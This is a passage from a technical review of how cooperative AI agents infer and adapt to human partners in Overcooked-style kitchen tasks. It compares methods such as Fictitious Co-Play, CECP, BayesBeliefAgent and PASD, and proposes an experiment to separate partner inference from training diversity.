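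The robot's behaviour depended on how much the person was assumed to remember. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers assumed that people remember only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping modes, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person returned to their original mode, it matched what the robot had just done, so the robot inferred that the person was following it. With three steps of memory, the robot could recognise that the person was insisting on their own way. However, the planning problem grows exponentially with the length of memory, and a longer memory makes the robot slower to respond to real changes.

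Two common designs are special cases of this approach. According to *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a robot that assumes an adaptability of 0 and values the goals equally helps with the user's goal, while one that assumes an adaptability of 1 always heads for the best goal. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that teams performed better when robots used the mutual model than when robots only adapted to the person, and that trust ratings were similar. The experiments covered shared carrying, passing in a hallway and control of a robotic arm.

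People can also adapt without copying the robot. In a task from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a robot clearing a table doesn't know where one of the bins is and may knock another bin off the table while reaching for a bottle. A person who has seen this happen may start moving the bins out of the way. They have changed their policy because they learned something about the robot, and a model in which people can only adopt the robot's mode would miss this change.

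Adaptability may not be a fixed trait either. Some people in the hallway experiment said they did not give way because the robot had given way in the table task. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people become less willing to adapt as they come to expect the robot to adapt, but they did not test this. If they are right, a person will adapt less readily after the robot has given way, and the robot's earlier estimate of α will be too high.

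## Whether better inference makes a better teammate

Predicting a partner and helping one are different abilities, so an assistant can improve at the first without improving at the second. For example, it may notice at once that its partner has switched from fetching onions to fetching dishes, but to help, it also has to put down the dish it is carrying and go for an onion.

Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program a model of its partner, a human proxy. With an exact model of the proxy, the planner did much better than one that expected an optimal partner. With a model cloned from recordings of other people, it got stuck in loops. Yet an agent trained with the same cloned model as its partner played well with the proxy. The planner relied on every prediction being right, while the trained agent had probably practised recovering when its partner did something unexpected.

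### Three ways to act on a posterior

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to its partner being the onion cook and 0.4 to its partner being the dish cook. It can see what its partner is doing only from the counter, and it doesn't learn the score until the end of the shift. The table shows the points for one turn.

| Assistant's action | With the onion cook | With the dish cook | Average |
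|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a dish | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fetch an onion | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Wash up | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chop at the counter | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An assistant that responds only to its partner's most likely policy assumes its partner is the onion cook and fetches a dish, which earns 6 points on average. An assistant that chooses the action with the highest average score across the possible policies washes up instead, which earns 7. If this is the last turn, no action has a higher average score than washing up.

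With two turns left, an assistant that plans for what it will learn does better. It chops at the counter first, sees which cook it has, and then fetches the right thing, for 5 + 10 = 15 points. Washing up twice earns 14, and fetching two dishes averages 12. Over 100 turns, chopping first earns 995 points and washing up earns 700. An assistant that only averages would never chop, because chopping is never the best action for the current turn.

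Responding to the most likely policy takes the least computation during play, since the designer can prepare one response per candidate in advance. TALENTS works this way. Averaging requires computing the value of each action with every candidate, and planning for later observations, as HBA does, takes even more computation. In most kitchens the assistant sees its partner whatever it does, so it learns about the partner even without planning to, and the simpler methods lose less than they do here.

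### One policy for every partner

There is a good case for skipping explicit inference. A designer can train one policy σ with many partners and choose whichever earns the most on average:

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[J(\sigma,\pi)\big]$$

Here *P* is the mix of training partners and *J* is the expected score of the pair. The assistant needs no list of types and has no posterior that could converge on the wrong cook. If one action works reasonably well with everyone, like washing up in the example, the assistant will learn it in training.

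If σ can remember the partner's actions, the best solution to this problem is the same as planning for later observations, with the training mix as the prior. It looks from the counter whenever looking is worthwhile. A policy with memory can therefore act on a guess about its partner, even a wrong one, without being programmed to guess. Only a policy without memory is sure to avoid this, but its response to the partner can depend only on what the current situation reveals.

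In 2019 Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with a model that imitated humans had helped their agent only because the model behaved erratically and exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but added that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) gave that idea strong support in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points and saved three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. The different starting points lead to different conventions, and the early snapshots stand in for unskilled partners. They then trained a final agent with all the snapshots as partners.

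The final agent did much better when it had trained with unskilled partners as well as finished ones. The agent and a human proxy then made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with finished partners. The agent and an untrained partner made 8.6, compared with 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human play (*p* < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. Like the human players, it used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

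In *JaxAHT*, the researchers trained a specialist agent with each test partner alone to estimate the highest possible score with that partner. Some agents that had trained with many partners scored higher with a test partner than its specialist did. The researchers suggest that some partners are hard to learn with from scratch, and that practice with other partners carries over. An assistant that identified its partner perfectly and switched to the specialist could therefore score lower than one that used a general policy without identifying its partner.

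### Successors to Fictitious Co-Play

Later projects mostly changed the training partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, which draws its partners from a generative model. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses varied partners that play imperfectly. It reports that its agent coordinated well with 40 people in one-minute games, although scores were generally lower than with artificial partners. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) argues that varied partners aren't enough in kitchens that demand close collaboration, so it also trains the assistant to steer the team.

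Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent, CECP, trains with six self-play agents and their earlier snapshots in randomly generated kitchens, and also learns to predict the next state of the game. In their study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play and four other methods in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. CECP had not trained in either kitchen, while most of the other methods had. People rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

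CECP has no explicit posterior, but it appears to infer something about its partner. Zhang and colleagues could read an artificial partner's skill level from the agent's internal state, with increasing accuracy as the game went on. The agent also acted on the partner's skill level. In one situation on Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, but with a beginner it tended to use the other pot, where the onion would complete a soup.

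Removing the prediction task lowered CECP's scores with artificial partners, but nobody tested the version without it with people. CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. That correlation doesn't show that prediction raised the scores, because skilled players may be both easier to predict and better at making soup.

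*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) also found that agents can learn to model partners without any special design. Agents with memory, trained with partners of varied ability, delivered 9.43 soups per game with new partners. Similar agents trained with only one partner delivered 5.8, and an agent without memory delivered 1.08. These agents saw the kitchen only from their own position, so some of the benefit of memory probably came from keeping track of the kitchen. In Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments with the BPD, by contrast, memory made almost no difference.

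### BayesBeliefAgent

Goel and colleagues directly studied how an agent turns beliefs into actions. Their BayesBeliefAgent uses a language model to choose a skill, such as chopping or washing plates, then carries it out over many time steps. The agent can therefore finish a job even after inferring, halfway through, that its partner has started the same one.

BayesBeliefAgent sets its prior for the partner's current skill by counting the skills the partner seems to have completed earlier in the game. It adds one to each count so that no skill starts with zero probability. It then updates its belief after each movement, using a window of at most ten steps.

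Before each update, the agent checks how probable the partner's recent movements were under the skill it considered most likely. If that probability is below 0.04, the agent can stop what it is doing and ask the language model for a new plan. The check comes first because the update may shift the posterior to a skill that explains those movements, which would hide the contradiction.

Several conditions keep the agent from overreacting. Its estimate must have stayed the same for three updates, with a probability of at least 0.65. The agent must also be partway through a skill, and at least six steps must have passed since its last interruption. The threshold is still fairly crude because it applies to the product of the movements' probabilities over the whole window, so ten movements with a probability of 0.7 each would also fall below it.

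Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 artificial partners in three kitchens. Each partner had learned to favour or avoid certain jobs. The partners fell into three groups, based on whether those jobs involved plates and washing, cooking, or fetching ingredients. In the table, BayesBeliefAgent's figure comes first and the comparison agent's second.

| Share of decisions | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
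|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the partner's skill | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Acted against a correct belief | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Did the same job as the partner | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

The second row counts only decisions where the agent had identified the partner's skill correctly. It shows how often the agent still chose or continued a job that didn't complement the partner's. In Open, BayesBeliefAgent did this half as often, although its predictions were hardly any better.

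The identity of the comparison agent is unclear. The paper calls it ProAgent, an existing language-model planner that doesn't stop a skill in response to a change in the partner. But an appendix reports exactly the same differences for a comparison with a version of BayesBeliefAgent that has its interruptions switched off. If that version was the comparison agent, the equal accuracy would be unsurprising, since both versions use the same inference. Either way, the agents used their predictions differently.

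The scoring also relies on the researchers' fixed table of which jobs go together. Joining the partner's job always counts as a mistake, even when help would be useful.

### Rewards and replanning

The next table gives rewards with GPT-4o as the language model, averaged over the three groups of partners.

| Kitchen | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | TALENTS | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1,097 | 556 | 904 | 747 |
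| Ring | 467 | 248 | 1,064 | 879 |
| Forced Coordination | 14 | 3 | 42 | 55 |

BayesBeliefAgent's average score was roughly double ProAgent's in Open and Ring. The paper says that BayesBeliefAgent beat ProAgent in every layout, but with the cooking group in Open, BayesBeliefAgent scored 337 and ProAgent scored 388.

TALENTS and GAMMA, which were trained with reinforcement learning, did much better in Ring and Forced Coordination. GAMMA doesn't explicitly estimate its partner's type during play, so in these kitchens a well-trained general policy worked better than explicit inference with a weaker planner. Goel and colleagues also consider the language-model planner the main bottleneck.

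They then removed parts of the agent. The full agent uses its belief about what the partner is doing to decide when to interrupt the language model and make it reconsider. It also includes that belief in the model's instructions. With the plates-and-washing group in Open, the interruptions helped more than the added instructions. The full agent scored 1,533, compared with 1,405 with interruptions only, 1,190 with the added instructions only and 1,080 with neither.

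This pattern didn't hold everywhere. Goel and colleagues compared the full agent with the version that never interrupts itself in seven settings. Interruptions clearly reduced actions against a correct belief in five settings, but clearly raised the reward in only two of those five. Both were in Open, with gains of 343 points (95% interval 75 to 601) and 310 points (42 to 566).

BayesBeliefAgent's most consistent advantage was that it needed few new plans. With the plates-and-washing group in Open, it replanned twice per game.

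| When the agent replans | Reward | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts its belief | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| The partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| A second language model advises it | 1,480 | 119 |

All four versions gave the language model the same belief, so this comparison concerns only the timing of replanning. Good timing saved a lot of computation but hardly changed the score. With the cooking group, however, replanning every ten steps earned 515 points and the contradiction test only 337, so the test may have missed some moments when a new plan would have helped.

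No people took part, and the results depended heavily on the partner. In Open with TALENTS as the partner, ProAgent scored 1,934 and BayesBeliefAgent 1,917. In Ring with the same partner, ProAgent scored 721 and BayesBeliefAgent 1,792. People adapt to their partners too, and a partner who adapts well can sometimes make up for an assistant that doesn't.

### What human studies isolate

The most direct human test of partner prediction comes from *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. Its assistant, Co-π-tree, consists of rules written by a language model. One set predicts the partner's next job, and another chooses the assistant's job in response. The researchers compared three versions with 20 volunteers, nearly all new to the game:

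- the full assistant, which uses its prediction to choose an action;
- a version whose author, the language model, wrote the prediction rules first, but whose action rules don't use the prediction;
- a version with no prediction rules at all.

The full assistant had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, and the version without prediction had the lowest. Most, but not all, of the comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers assigned volunteers to kitchens, so a comparison within one kitchen includes at most 20 people.

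With artificial partners, the full assistant averaged 154 points over all kitchens and positions. The version that ignores its predictions averaged 155, and the version without prediction rules averaged 145. Thinking about the partner while writing the rules therefore added about half a soup's worth of points, but using the predictions during play added nothing. The researchers suggest that artificial partners' actions may be harder to interpret or predict.

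Co-π-tree predicts from fixed rules about what the partner is holding and has just done, so it makes the same prediction for two people in the same situation with the same recent actions, whatever their habits. The study is therefore evidence that anticipating a partner's next job helps, but it doesn't test whether learning about an individual helps.

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) reports larger differences. Its agent, PASD, learns a set of skills, with an extra reward for keeping each skill consistent across partners and distinct from the other skills. The study compared PASD with HiPT, an earlier agent that also chooses among learned skills. Of the 25 people recruited, 19 completed sessions with both agents.

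| Kitchen | HiPT | PASD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 62.5 | 56% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

The paper's text reports increases of 22% to 47%, which doesn't match its table. The increases are large in both, between 1.3 and 3.1 standard deviations if the reported spreads describe differences between players. In the last three kitchens, though, they are about one soup or less.

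Both agents trained with the same artificial partners, so variety among partners can't explain the difference. But PASD and HiPT also learn their skills differently, and neither calculates a posterior. PASD may do better because it recognises people's habits or because its skills are more useful with anyone. Testing a version of PASD that couldn't see the partner's past actions would help show which explanation is right.

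### When inference should pay

The most that knowing the partner could add in one turn is the difference between choosing after learning the policy and choosing before:

$$\sum_{\pi}P(\pi)\max_a u(a,\pi)\;-\;\max_a\sum_{\pi}P(\pi)\,u(a,\pi)$$

where *u*(*a*, π) is the payoff of action *a* with a partner who follows π. In the example with two cooks, this is 10 − 7 = 3 points per turn. Looking from the counter costs 2 points compared with washing up, so the assistant earns the cost back on the next turn.

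Inference helps less when partners are similar. If 95% of partners were onion cooks, always fetching a dish would average 9.5 points, and knowing the partner could add only half a point per turn. The same is true if the cooks differ but one response suits both, for example if washing up earned 9.5 points with either. In both cases, looking loses 4.5 points, which take nine more turns to recover, so the assistant shouldn't look in a shorter task.

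The length of a study therefore affects which assistants look good. People played 200 steps with each agent in Zhang and colleagues' study, but eight games totalling 1,600 steps with each in *CooT*. An assistant that learns about individuals has more chance to benefit in the longer format, and people have more time to learn about the assistant.

These conditions fit the results in *JaxAHT*, where partner modelling helped in Overcooked but not in foraging. They aren't sufficient, because the assistant must also be able to carry out the right response. BayesBeliefAgent identified its partner's skill 61% of the time in Forced Coordination but delivered almost nothing.

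### Separating inference from training diversity

An assistant that trains with many partners gets practice with unfamiliar situations and can also learn to tell partners apart. Comparing one complete method with another can't show whether the practice or the ability to tell partners apart raised the score.

An experiment with four assistants could separate the effect of inferring a partner's policy from the effect of training with more partners. All four would have the same network and the same amount of training, but two would train with a few partners and two with many. Within each pair, one assistant would receive a posterior over the partner's policy, updated during play, and the other would always receive the prior. None could have any other memory of the partner's actions, because an assistant with that memory might infer the policy without being given the posterior. The assistants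 that receive only the prior would have to train that way from the start, since an agent used to an informative posterior might play badly without one.

The same people would then play with all four assistants in random order, in games long enough for the posterior to settle. If variety in training accounts for most of the improvement, assistants trained with many partners should do better whether or not they receive a posterior. If inference matters, assistants that receive a posterior should score higher than equally trained ones that don't, and the gap should grow during the game.

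*JaxAHT* comes closest to this design. It trained MeLIBA, LIAM and an ordinary agent for the same number of steps with each of two partner populations, one from Fictitious Co-Play and one chosen for its varied conventions. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did best with both populations, so its advantage didn't come from having more varied partners. But the ordinary agent may have modelled its partners implicitly, and none of the partners was a live person.

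A smaller test could have people play with TALENTS and with its one-cluster version, which has nothing to infer. Both versions already exist.
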